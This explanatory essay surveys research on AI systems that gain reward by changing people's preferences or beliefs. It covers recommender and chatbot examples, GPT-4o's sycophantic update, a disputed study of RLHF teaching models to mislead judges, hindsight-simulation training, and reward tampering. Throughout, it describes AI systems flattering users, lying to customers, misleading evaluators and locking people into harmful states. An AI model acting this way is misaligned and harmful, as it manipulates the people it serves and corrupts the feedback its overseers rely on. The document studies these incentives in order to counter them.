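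The remaining effect is in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can leave out the later harm that influence causes. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender chooses between clickbait and ordinary news. Clickbait gets a better immediate reaction from a user who still trusts the recommendations, but it leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers their scores from then on. At horizon 1, the best choice is clickbait. With a longer horizon, the total includes those later scores, so the best choice is news, at least until the last step, when there are no later scores to lower. Avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

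A myopic system also doesn't help someone who has already changed. If Bob arrives as a conspiracy theorist, showing him more content gives a reward of 100 at that step and doing nothing gives −100, so the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

Something like the clickbait problem seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. One of several changes was a new reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable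 answers. The company's first explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are mostly the same momentary reactions that the new signal rewarded, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that those reactions were a bad guide.

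The episode shows that approval in the moment can reward behaviour that a company, on reflection, doesn't want. It leaves open whether the model earned more reward by changing its users, because OpenAI altered several things at once, never published how much the thumbs signal contributed, and did not report whether users' later evaluations had shifted.

Choosing a medium horizon is not a general solution. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. At horizons of 2 to 5 steps, influence is possible but gives less total reward than doing nothing. It gives more from 6 to 15 steps, and less again from 16 onwards, because the total then includes enough of the later, negative rewards. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is optimal at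 every odd horizon and at no even one, though this is unlikely to arise in a product. A more realistic worry is that a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait and thereby gives the system time to learn how to make people addicted.

### How a greedy system comes to plan ahead

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Many recommenders choose one item at a time, with no explicit planning, but rank the items by a prediction of some long-term quantity. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 ranked videos by how long it predicted a user would watch over the whole session. Such a system looks myopic because it picks the item with the highest prediction. But the prediction depends on what the recommender will show later in the session, and that changes whenever developers retrain it.

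Bob's three-step session shows what retraining can do. Suppose a model takes the step number, Bob's current state and the AI's next action, and predicts the total of his real-time scores from the current step to the end of the session. The first batch of data comes from a system that shows conspiracy content at random 10% of the time. Later batches come from whatever recommender the developers have deployed, with just enough random variation that every case occurs.

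| Data used to fit the model | Prediction at step 1 for doing nothing | Prediction at step 1 for showing content |
|---|---|---|
| Random system | 0.1 | −188.9 |
| First greedy recommender | 30 | 100 |

In the random data, an early exposure to the content turns out badly because Bob becomes influenced and the system then usually does nothing, which influenced Bob hates. The first greedy recommender therefore leaves natural Bob alone, but it also learns to show more content to influenced Bob on the rare occasions when he appears. Once it behaves that way, an accidental exposure at step 1 leads to two steps that Bob enjoys, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. The next version of the model learns this from the data, and the next recommender shows Bob the content from the start.

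Every version of this recommender only chose the item with the highest predicted value, but after two rounds it had arrived at the policy that a system planning three steps ahead would choose. Carroll and colleagues point out that the cycle is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and improving it. If the estimates are accurate enough, policy iteration converges on the best long-horizon policy. They suggest treating the effective horizon of such a system as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises.

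It is unclear how closely real recommenders follow this path. Long-term predictions are hard to get right, users and content change between rounds, and companies often filter or rearrange the final list. These might weaken the effect, but Carroll and colleagues knew of no study that had measured by how much.

### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Bob disagreed with himself, so someone could say that real-time reward merely encoded one side of the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which there is no disagreement. The AI can do nothing or influence the person. As before, influence puts the person in a new state for the next step, and doing nothing returns them to the original one.

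| Person's state | AI does nothing | AI influences them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both states the person would rather the AI did nothing. Over three steps, inaction scores 15 by the original state's standards and 75 by the influenced state's, and no other policy scores higher by either standard. But inaction gets only 15 in real-time reward, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing gets 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes real-time reward therefore influences the person, who never wants it to, because the person scores everything higher while influenced.

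Each score in the second row is 20 higher than the one above it. A person who only compares options, without scoring them, would make the same choices in both states. The 20-point difference, on which the incentive entirely depends, would therefore not appear in the data.

This problem affects any system that learns real-time reward from comparisons, because comparisons fix only the gaps between scores. Adding a constant c_θ to every score in state θ changes none of the person's choices, but the total that the system maximises becomes

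U_RT(ξ) + Σ c_θt

The added amount rewards or penalizes every step the person spends in a given state. Comparisons within each state do not limit its size.

Lowering both of influenced Bob's scores by 50 reversed the result over three steps, but with four or more steps, influencing him again yields more total reward. If the developers subtract 200 instead, his choices still don't change. Conspiracy content now earns −100 and doing nothing earns −300, so the best step with influenced Bob earns −100, compared with 10 for leaving natural Bob alone. This removes the incentive to influence him at every horizon, as would any subtraction of 90 or more.

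Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem in general terms in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function is partially identifiable when other reward functions would have produced exactly the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. They point out that this is often harmless. If all the candidates lead to the same policy, it doesn't matter which one the developers learn. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R would generate and g(R) the result the developers want to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R_1) = f(R_2) always implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).

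Their framework assumes one fixed reward function, but the test also applies here. Let f be all the comparisons Bob would make in each of his two states, and let g be the best policy. Initial and fixed-state reward pass the test because each uses scores from only one state. Real-time reward fails because subtracting 200 from the scores Bob gives in his influenced state leaves f unchanged but reverses g. Whether the same data are sufficient can therefore depend on the objective.

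A reward model fitted to such comparisons will still produce some level for each state. That level may come from the model's initial weights or from how it generalises between states, but it doesn't come from Bob. Engagement data avoid this gap because, by convention, a click counts as one click whoever makes it, which gives a common scale across states. But the data don't show that a click from an influenced user is worth as much as a click from the same user a month earlier. The simulation of recommenders also had a common scale, because its definition of engagement used one formula for all preferences.

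Developers could ask Bob whether he would rather spend tomorrow as his natural self or as a conspiracy theorist, which would give them information about the missing constant. But he has to answer in one state or the other, and his answers in the two states may well conflict.

### The defence of real-time reward

A defender of real-time reward can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it counts against the objective. If influenced Bob's experience is worth 100 per step and natural Bob's only 10, then perhaps the AI should change him, and readers' discomfort is a prejudice against conspiracy theorists. The same argument applies to the person whose scores all rise by 20, since a friend who could reliably put someone in a state where everything went better for them might well do it.

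Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence needs two assumptions, both of which philosophers contest. The first is that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. They admit that they can't press this objection far, because nearly all the objectives they compare are also sums. The second is that scores from different states of the same person are on a common scale. They take no position on this, but add that even someone who accepts it needs the learned scores to be accurate enough for the comparison to be meaningful. For the person who always prefers inaction, they favour autonomy. They hold that if both selves agree that they don't want to be influenced, the system should not overrule them on the basis of its own sums.

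The defence seems strongest when the scores measure how someone feels on a scale with a meaningful zero. A patient's hourly pain reports come close to this, and adding them up is at least sensible. Most feedback to AI systems, such as a click or a choice between two replies, is a reaction to what the system did and is weak evidence of how well the person's life is going at that moment.

Over 30 steps, natural Bob could stop the AI only by scoring the first exposure below −2,600, rather than at −100. A defender might argue that he should do so if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, because his score should reflect everything that would follow from that exposure. But Carroll and colleagues observe that this turns the scores into votes. If natural Bob may exaggerate his scores to get the outcome he wants, influenced Bob may do the same, and each can keep exaggerating further to override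 the other, without limit.

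## Feedback from a state the interaction produced

Natural Bob can exaggerate his scores only if somebody records them. Often nobody does, because developers ask for a single judgment at the end, once the person has read the whole reply or finished the whole conversation. Such judgments correspond to final reward, which scores every step from the state the interaction left the person in:

U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

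Here θ_H is the person's state after the last action. This choice is attractive because people often understand better afterwards what they wanted. Paul and Sunstein, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, propose a similar test for nudges, which are attempts to steer someone's choices. A nudge passes as legitimate if the person later judges themselves better off. Pettigrew objects that this test misleads when the nudge worked by manipulating the person's preferences.

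Final reward does handle some cases well. In the clickbait example from the discussion of short horizons, a reader who ends up disillusioned rates the clickbait lower, so the best policy is to show ordinary news even when only one step remains.

Final reward handles Bob very badly. Influencing him is optimal even at H = 1, because showing him the content turns him into someone who scores it 100, while leaving him alone earns 10. Under real-time reward, influencing him became optimal only at H = 3. Under final reward, natural Bob's objection counts only if he is still natural at the end, so the optimal policy would be the same even if he scored the content at minus one million.

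This assumes that the influence always works. When an attempt fails, natural Bob gives the score, which is −100. If one exposure changes him with probability p, a single step of content has an expected score of 100p − 100(1 − p). This is higher than 10 only when p is above 55%, so a system that gets only one reply has to be quite persuasive for influence to improve its expected score. More steps allow more attempts. Suppose again that each exposure works 1% of the time and that Bob then stays influenced as long as the content continues. Under final reward, always showing the content beats leaving him alone from 80 steps onwards, compared with 124 under real-time reward.

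A system can also get a favourable evaluation by returning the person to an earlier state. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The policy that maximises final reward pushes him to write poetry at every step except the last. When the pushing stops, Derek goes back to longing to be a poet, so he approves of all the time he spent writing poetry, although it made him miserable.

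### What counts as a step

Whether standard RLHF for language models belongs here depends on how finely one divides the interaction. Carroll and colleagues match RLHF to different objectives as follows.

| What counts as a step | What the system is trained to maximise | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| A token, which is a word or part of a word | The score of one response, given after reading all of it | Final reward |
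| A conversation turn | The score of the next response only | Myopic reward |
| A conversation turn, with a frozen reward model scoring long simulated conversations | The total over the whole conversation | Initial reward |

The first two rows describe the same training run. The last row describes an extension of that run, in which developers learn what someone wants at the start and then train the system over many simulated turns.

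In the token description, each word is an action that may slightly shift the reader's view. For example, a flattering first paragraph can change how the reader responds to the last one. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. The description also requires annotators to begin every response in the same state, unaffected by the previous one.

Under the turn description, nothing after the response counts, so plans that run across several turns earn no extra reward. But the name "myopic" makes this sound safer than it is. Strictly defined, myopic reward uses the person's state before the action, whereas an annotator judges a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their state. Carroll and colleagues note in passing that the learned reward could belong to either the earlier or the later state, depending on how one models the feedback.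 In the earlier one-step example with Bob, that choice determines whether the AI should leave him alone or influence him.

The two descriptions are therefore compatible. Standard RLHF can reward a response for persuading its reader by the time they finish reading, but it doesn't reward the system for giving a worse response now to make the reader easier to please later.

Comparisons complicate this a little. A real annotator reads both responses and then chooses in one state, which both have shaped, whereas the token description has the annotator score each response from the state that response alone produced and then pick the higher score. Suppose a conspiratorial reply influences Bob and the effect lasts until he chooses. He then scores that reply 100 and the neutral one −100, because the conspiratorial reply has also changed how he sees the neutral one. If he had judged them separately,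 the neutral reply would have scored 10. The joint comparison does avoid the need for a common scale between natural and influenced Bob, because influenced Bob gives both scores.

### Annotators and users

Bob is both the user and the evaluator, but in much of RLHF these are different people. Training gives a system an incentive to change whoever evaluates it. If users rate their own conversations, that means changing the users, but if paid annotators read transcripts of other people's conversations, the direct incentive is to change the annotators.

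If a chatbot makes a lonely user dependent on it, the user's devotion doesn't raise the chatbot's reward when an annotator scores the transcript, and the annotator may well find the devotion alarming. An annotator is also less likely than the user to be pleased by praise for the user's terrible business plan. Users' own ratings therefore probably reward flattery more than annotators' ratings do, which fits OpenAI's view that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

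Annotators protect users less well against techniques that work on any reader. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF may teach a model to win annotators over by sounding authoritative or hiding information. A response that sounds authoritative to an annotator will probably sound authoritative to a user too. Carroll and colleagues leave open how closely the incentive to influence annotators matches an incentive to influence users.

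An annotator's state also carries over from one task to the next. Someone who has just read forty evasive answers may rate the forty-first more harshly. Standard training credits each response only with its own score, so the carryover adds noise to the data but doesn't reward the system for wearing annotators down.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead their judges?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training had made models more convincing without making them more correct. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers checked these judgments against the correct answers.

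| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of them. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the judges depended heavily on the model's argument. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, even when the programs were wrong.

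People widely cited this result as proof that RLHF teaches deception, but it no longer supports that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic, including one that cut off text the model needed. They argue that a model that can't learn to be right will naturally learn to be persuasive. They corrected and re-ran one experiment, on question answering with the general reward model. Using a newer language model and making the setup slightly more realistic were enough to make the misleading behaviour disappear, although the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to make the model's answers much more accurate. They didn't re-run the programming experiment, but they found that about 35% of its prompts were also cut short.

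One of the reviewers is the Carroll who led the work on DR-MDPs, and DR-MDP theory predicts the incentive that the original experiment seemed to show. Chandna and colleagues say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They undermine the evidence that standard training leads models to act on those incentives in this setting. The judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so models can fool people at this rate, but those models came from a process that had made it very hard to succeed honestly.

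That condition matters outside the experiment too, because the incentive to mislead should be strongest where no honest answer can please the person.

### Asking again after the outcome

When a shop has nothing suitable in stock, an honest answer disappoints the customer, while a false one pleases them until the parcel arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around this case, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Before anyone gives feedback, another AI model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out.

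The argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation that has just ended. Let s be the condition of the world at that point, for example whether a particular television has 8K resolution. Let z be the customer's state of mind, and w the customer's preferences. EU(s, z; w) is the reward the customer can expect over the next N steps, given how someone in state of mind z will act:

EU(s, z; w) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; w)], summed over t = k, …, k + N

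The conversation ends at time k, a_t is the customer's action at time t, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The two values are then:

Foresight value = E[EU(s, z; w)], with s drawn from the customer's belief b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; w)], with s drawn from the simulator's belief P(s | z_W)

Here z_W is the simulator's own information. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. The customer's belief b depends on z, which the chatbot has just been shaping, but the simulator's belief needn't depend on the conversation, because developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

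Suppose the customer needs 8K and no television in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable item scores 1. The chatbot claims that one of the televisions has 8K. The customer is 90% sure that this is true and expects that television to be the cheapest one with 8K. The foresight value of the lie is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for telling the truth and selling nothing, so feedback at this point favours the lie. In the simulation, the customer buys the television and finds that it isn't 8K. The hindsight value of the lie is therefore −1, which is lower than the 0 for telling the truth.

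The chatbot therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes, which now affect its score only if they lead to a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulator's mistakes. They are right that the chatbot can't distort the simulator, but it could still learn to exploit existing mistakes. If the simulator always overrates a certain brand, training will favour recommending it.

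#### The experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and online courses. In each setting the chatbot saw a table of three options with eight features each, and the customer had to ask about those features. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two chatbots had given better service. With partial hindsight, the simulated customer learned only whether the chosen item met the requirement.

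In the marketplace, one chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71, and its customers were usually worse off than if they had bought nothing. The same model trained with partial hindsight had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model ran the simulation, utility was still positive, at 0.12. For the restaurant and course chatbots too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

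A language model supplied all the training feedback, so these results depend on how closely it resembles people. To check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority on the preferred shop in all ten and matched people's actions 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 90% of the time would still match it in all ten about a third of the time.

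In the more valuable test, 200 people acted as customers. Half used a marketplace chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. Returns were the measure of regret.

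| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer either one. After people learned one further fact, the average rating of the first chatbot fell by more than a point, while that of the second did not change. People's initial satisfaction with the first chatbot was also not significantly correlated with how well they had done.

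This is the clearest evidence here that people's judgments at the end of an interaction can differ from their judgments after its consequences, because the same people gave both. But the setting made a difference more likely, since the customers had no other way to check a claim, they weren't spending their own money, and the whole study took about five minutes. It is hard to guess from this how large the difference would be for, say, career advice.

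Partial hindsight can also fail to penalize a chatbot for hiding a better option. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot presented the more expensive one as the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have found that its racks were adjustable. By the study's measure, the purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, while the cheaper model would have scored 1. Partial hindsight never shows the customer the dishwasher they didn't buy, so their feedback can't penalize the chatbot for the omission.

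### What hindsight leaves in place

Simulated outcomes correct a person's beliefs about what will happen, but not a change in what the person wants. Liang and colleagues use the same preferences w in both of their formulas, and the conversation can't alter them.

Suppose the chatbot could change the customer's requirement, and it persuades a customer who wanted 8K resolution that 4K is good enough. The customer buys a 4K television, learns its resolution from the simulation, and has no regrets. The purchase scores −1 by the original requirement but is fine by the new one. The chatbot's persuasion might be excellent advice for someone with nothing to watch in 8K, or it might be a way of clearing old stock, and the customer's feedback would look the same in both cases. Liang and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this problem because each simulated customer was told to treat the requirement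 as absolute.

In the notation above, w becomes w(z), a set of preferences that depends on the state of mind the chatbot produced. The hindsight value is then the expectation of EU(s, z; w(z)), which the chatbot can raise by changing w. This is the same as final reward, except with better information about outcomes. Influenced Bob could watch a perfectly accurate simulation of his life as a conspiracy theorist and still score it 100.

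A longer simulation wouldn't necessarily help. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most proportional to γ^(N + 1), so with enough steps the feedback gets arbitrarily close to that of someone who has seen every consequence. But they assume that preferences stay fixed. With real people, waiting longer reveals more consequences but also gives their preferences more time to change. Developers could instead show the simulated outcome to someone who had no part in the conversation. The chatbot couldn't have influenced that person's preferences, but the objective would no longer be final reward.

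Some evidence suggests that people can live through bad consequences and keep approving of what led to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, the researchers found signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

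A summary of about 50 such cases describes users who lost money, damaged relationships or became isolated. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, even though they had seen real outcomes, which is more than any simulation offers. A language model wrote the summary from transcripts, and Sharma and colleagues warn that such summaries weren't always faithful, so the details don't deserve much weight.

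They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, approval was still above average when the distortion concerned beliefs, but well below average when it concerned values or actions, for example when someone had sent a message that Claude drafted and then felt that it wasn't really theirs.

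This fits the distinction between beliefs and values only loosely. The important factor seems to be whether the person has noticed that something went wrong. Users who regretted a message had noticed, and their ratings reflected this. Most users who had adopted a false belief had not, and they rated the conversation while still holding that belief, much as influenced Bob would.

The comparison is weaker than the one in the shopping study. Each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody gave a second one later, so Sharma and colleagues compare different people in different conversations. The low ratings for regretted actions also partly reflect how the cases were selected, since the researchers identified many of them by the user's expressions of regret. And someone who came to regret Claude's advice a month later would probably not return to the old conversation to change a thumbs up,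 so end-of-conversation ratings will tend to miss people whose judgment changed afterwards.

Training directly on such ratings would reward disempowering responses. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude had learned the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more responses didn't substantially change how often the selected response was disempowering. Developers had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, which may have offset what users like in the moment. It might also have mattered that some of its training data came from people judging other people's conversations, but the study wasn't designed to find out.

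## Feedback from one fixed state

A system gains nothing by winning over its judge if the judge's opinions were settled before the conversation began. Two objectives work this way. Initial reward scores every step by the state the person started in:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Fixed-state reward, which Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, scores every step by one state θ* that somebody has chosen:

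U_FS(ξ) = Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), summed over the same steps

However, Bob has to live with what the AI does as well as judge it, and his state of mind affects what he does next. An AI can therefore still have reason to change his state of mind if doing so produces something the fixed judge likes.

### Ways of fixing the judge

The simplest method is to learn a reward model once and freeze it. In a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues, the developers of a therapy chatbot fit a personal reward model to what a user, Charlie, currently wants. They then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations, which the frozen model scores. Later changes in what Charlie thinks don't affect the scores. This method matches initial reward only if finding out what Charlie wants doesn't change him, and a long interview about his anxieties might well change him.

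Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, instead of learning from their ratings. If someone demonstrates a task before training starts, and demonstrating it doesn't change their view of it, the system again optimises for the evaluations they held at the time.

Debiasing methods infer stable preferences from inconsistent behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who may hold false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6, and the health benefit of skipping it is worth 10 but arrives one step later. At the counter, the doughnut counts for 6 and the benefit for 10/2 = 5, so the person eats it. Four steps earlier, the doughnut counted for 6/5 = 1.2 and the benefit for 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so the person meant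 to skip it. The underlying values of 6 and 10 are the same at both times, so a developer who recovers them can use them as a fixed standard, under which skipping the doughnut is the better choice.

This reversal can't happen under exponential discounting, because each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Yet according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), current work in the field uses only exponential discounting, despite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting fits people better.

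Even when the bias is modelled, several sets of preferences may fit the same actions. The 2015 work inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from actions in a simple grid world, and often couldn't identify one set of preferences from only a few actions. Someone who eats a doughnut may be impulsive, may wrongly think it's healthy, or may just like doughnuts a lot. Treating the craving as the error and the morning's resolution as the truth is also a value judgment. Carroll and colleagues point out that economists have long explained away changes of preference as odd discounting of fixed preferences. They accept that this explains many economic choices, but say it doesn't explain people's behaviour more broadly.

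The most ambitious proposals use the evaluations of an idealised person who doesn't exist. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future AI serving humanity as a whole should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where their wishes converge. Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person, which makes it fixed-state reward for an idealised θ*. Nobody can collect ratings from that state, so somebody has to predict them from people as they are. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about a simulated grid of cells. If circumstances make that much difference to what people care about, the prediction may depend heavily on which circumstances the predictor imagines for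 them.

### Lock-in

Initial reward looks good in Bob's case partly because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, his influenced self's evaluations determine the reward at every step. Over ten steps, he gives 1,000 to constant conspiracy content and −1,000 to being left alone. The policy that is optimal under those evaluations keeps him influenced throughout, although without the AI he would have returned to his natural state after one step. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

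It persists even if Bob recovers by himself. Natural Bob wants the content to stop, but his current opinion doesn't count, so the AI shows him more of it until he is influenced again.

Developers could retrain the reward model periodically, but Carroll and colleagues warn that someone who is locked in may ask to stay that way. How much retraining helps depends on when it happens. Suppose that, whatever the AI does, outside events leave Bob natural after 5% of steps. The AI starts pulling him back at once, so a survey at a random moment finds him influenced 95% of the time, and the new model matches the old one. If a survey finds him natural, the new model rewards leaving him alone, and the AI stops pulling him back. This takes 20 surveys on average, or more than a year and a half at one survey a month.

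Lock-in can also mean preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. Charlie's chatbot may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed at the start, even if he was bound to question them later. Carroll and colleagues give a more mechanical example based on the video game *Overcooked*, where a person and a robot cook together. The person starts out caring only about the team's score and delivering plates, but doing a task makes them like it more. Delivering one onion would move their preference halfway towards onions. They would then want to spend more time on onions, which they didn't value at the start. So a robot trained on initial reward has an incentive to stop them from delivering any onions, even when delivering one would have raised the score.

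Some people want an assistant to keep following the preferences they had in their initial state. Alice asked hers to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and an assistant trained on initial reward would do so. It would also keep refusing if her health problems cleared up and she changed her mind for good reasons, unless her original instructions had allowed for that.

### The poet who hates poetry

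A system that works for someone's initial preferences will not necessarily try to preserve them. In an example Carroll and colleagues call the Writer's Curse, Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it unless his AI assistant pushes him. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek the poet scores his life at −10 per step. Suppose that ambitious Derek gives 10 to every step that begins with him living as a poet, and that both versions of him give 0 to every other step. Derek isn't a poet at step 1, but if the assistant pushes him throughout a ten-step interaction, he is a poet for the remaining nine steps. Ambitious Derek's total is then 90, the highest available, so this policy is optimal for initial reward. If each step is instead scored by Derek as he is at that step, the total is −90. If the assistant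 leaves him alone, both totals are 0.

The assistant has therefore served Derek's ambition by turning him into someone who no longer has it. Initial reward also puts no limit on the harm. If the poet scored his life at −1,000 per step, his total would be −9,000, but the initial-reward total would still be 90 and the assistant would push just as hard. Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. They seriously doubt that real-time reward is a good objective, but they think constant unhappiness in pursuit of an abandoned goal should carry some weight. A defender of initial reward can reply that Derek knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, though this is more convincing if he writes for a year than if he writes for the rest of his life.

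In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two.

| | Water drunk | Daily target | Score by his initial state | Score by his state at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| AI makes him anxious | 2 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

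The AI has solved the problem by the standards he started with, because he now drinks exactly what he originally wanted to. But he misses a higher target every day and worries about it.

The same problem can arise with an idealised judge. A calm and fully informed observer might think it better for a patient not to read about everything that could go wrong in tomorrow's operation. A system that optimises for that observer's judgement would then have an incentive to keep the patient less informed than the observer.

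### Rereading the judge at every step

Some of these failures come from never consulting the person again. A method from Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, does consult them again, while trying to keep the system from gaining by manipulating their answers. It is called TI-unaware reward modelling, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. At each step, the agent does the following:

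1. It fits a reward model to all the feedback it has received so far.
2. It simulates what would happen under each policy it could follow from now on.
3. It scores every simulated future with the reward model from step 1, as if no later feedback could alter that model.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total.

When more feedback arrives, the agent starts again, possibly with a different reward model and plan. The method is called unaware because the agent doesn't anticipate this when it plans. A plan gets no credit in the simulation for manipulating the user's later feedback, because that feedback isn't used in scoring.

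An agent that does anticipate the changes behaves worse. Everitt and Hutter describe a grid world in which an expert gives correct feedback about which objects to collect and a fool approves of everything. In one version, both chase the agent to give it feedback. An aware agent runs from both, because any new feedback would make its later actions serve a different goal. An unaware agent has no reason to flee from either or to seek out the expert, and a single meeting with the fool could derail it if the fool's feedback made it keep returning to him. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend collecting feedback that doesn't depend on where the agent is.

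Developers may also get the wrong kind of agent by accident. Everitt and Hutter note that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best possible actions will follow, may naturally produce unaware agents. SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce aware ones.

Carroll and colleagues list TI-unaware reward modelling as a form of initial reward. Elsewhere in the same paper they make a more exact comparison, with a system that replans at every step t by maximising

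E[Σ R_θt(s_τ, a_τ, s_τ+1)], summed over τ = t, …, t + H − 1

This system treats the person's current state θ_t as if it were the initial one, and does so afresh at each step. H is now how far ahead each plan looks, and the interaction can go on for longer. The difference matters a great deal to the people in the examples:

| Case | Starting state judges for good | Current state judges each new plan |
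|---|---|---|
| Bob starts out influenced | AI keeps him influenced | AI keeps him influenced |
| Influenced Bob recovers by chance | AI influences him again | AI leaves him alone |
| A friend converts natural Bob | AI does nothing, and he recovers | AI keeps him converted |
| A reader becomes disillusioned with clickbait | AI keeps serving clickbait | AI switches to news |
| Derek becomes a poet and hates it | AI keeps pushing him | AI stops pushing him |

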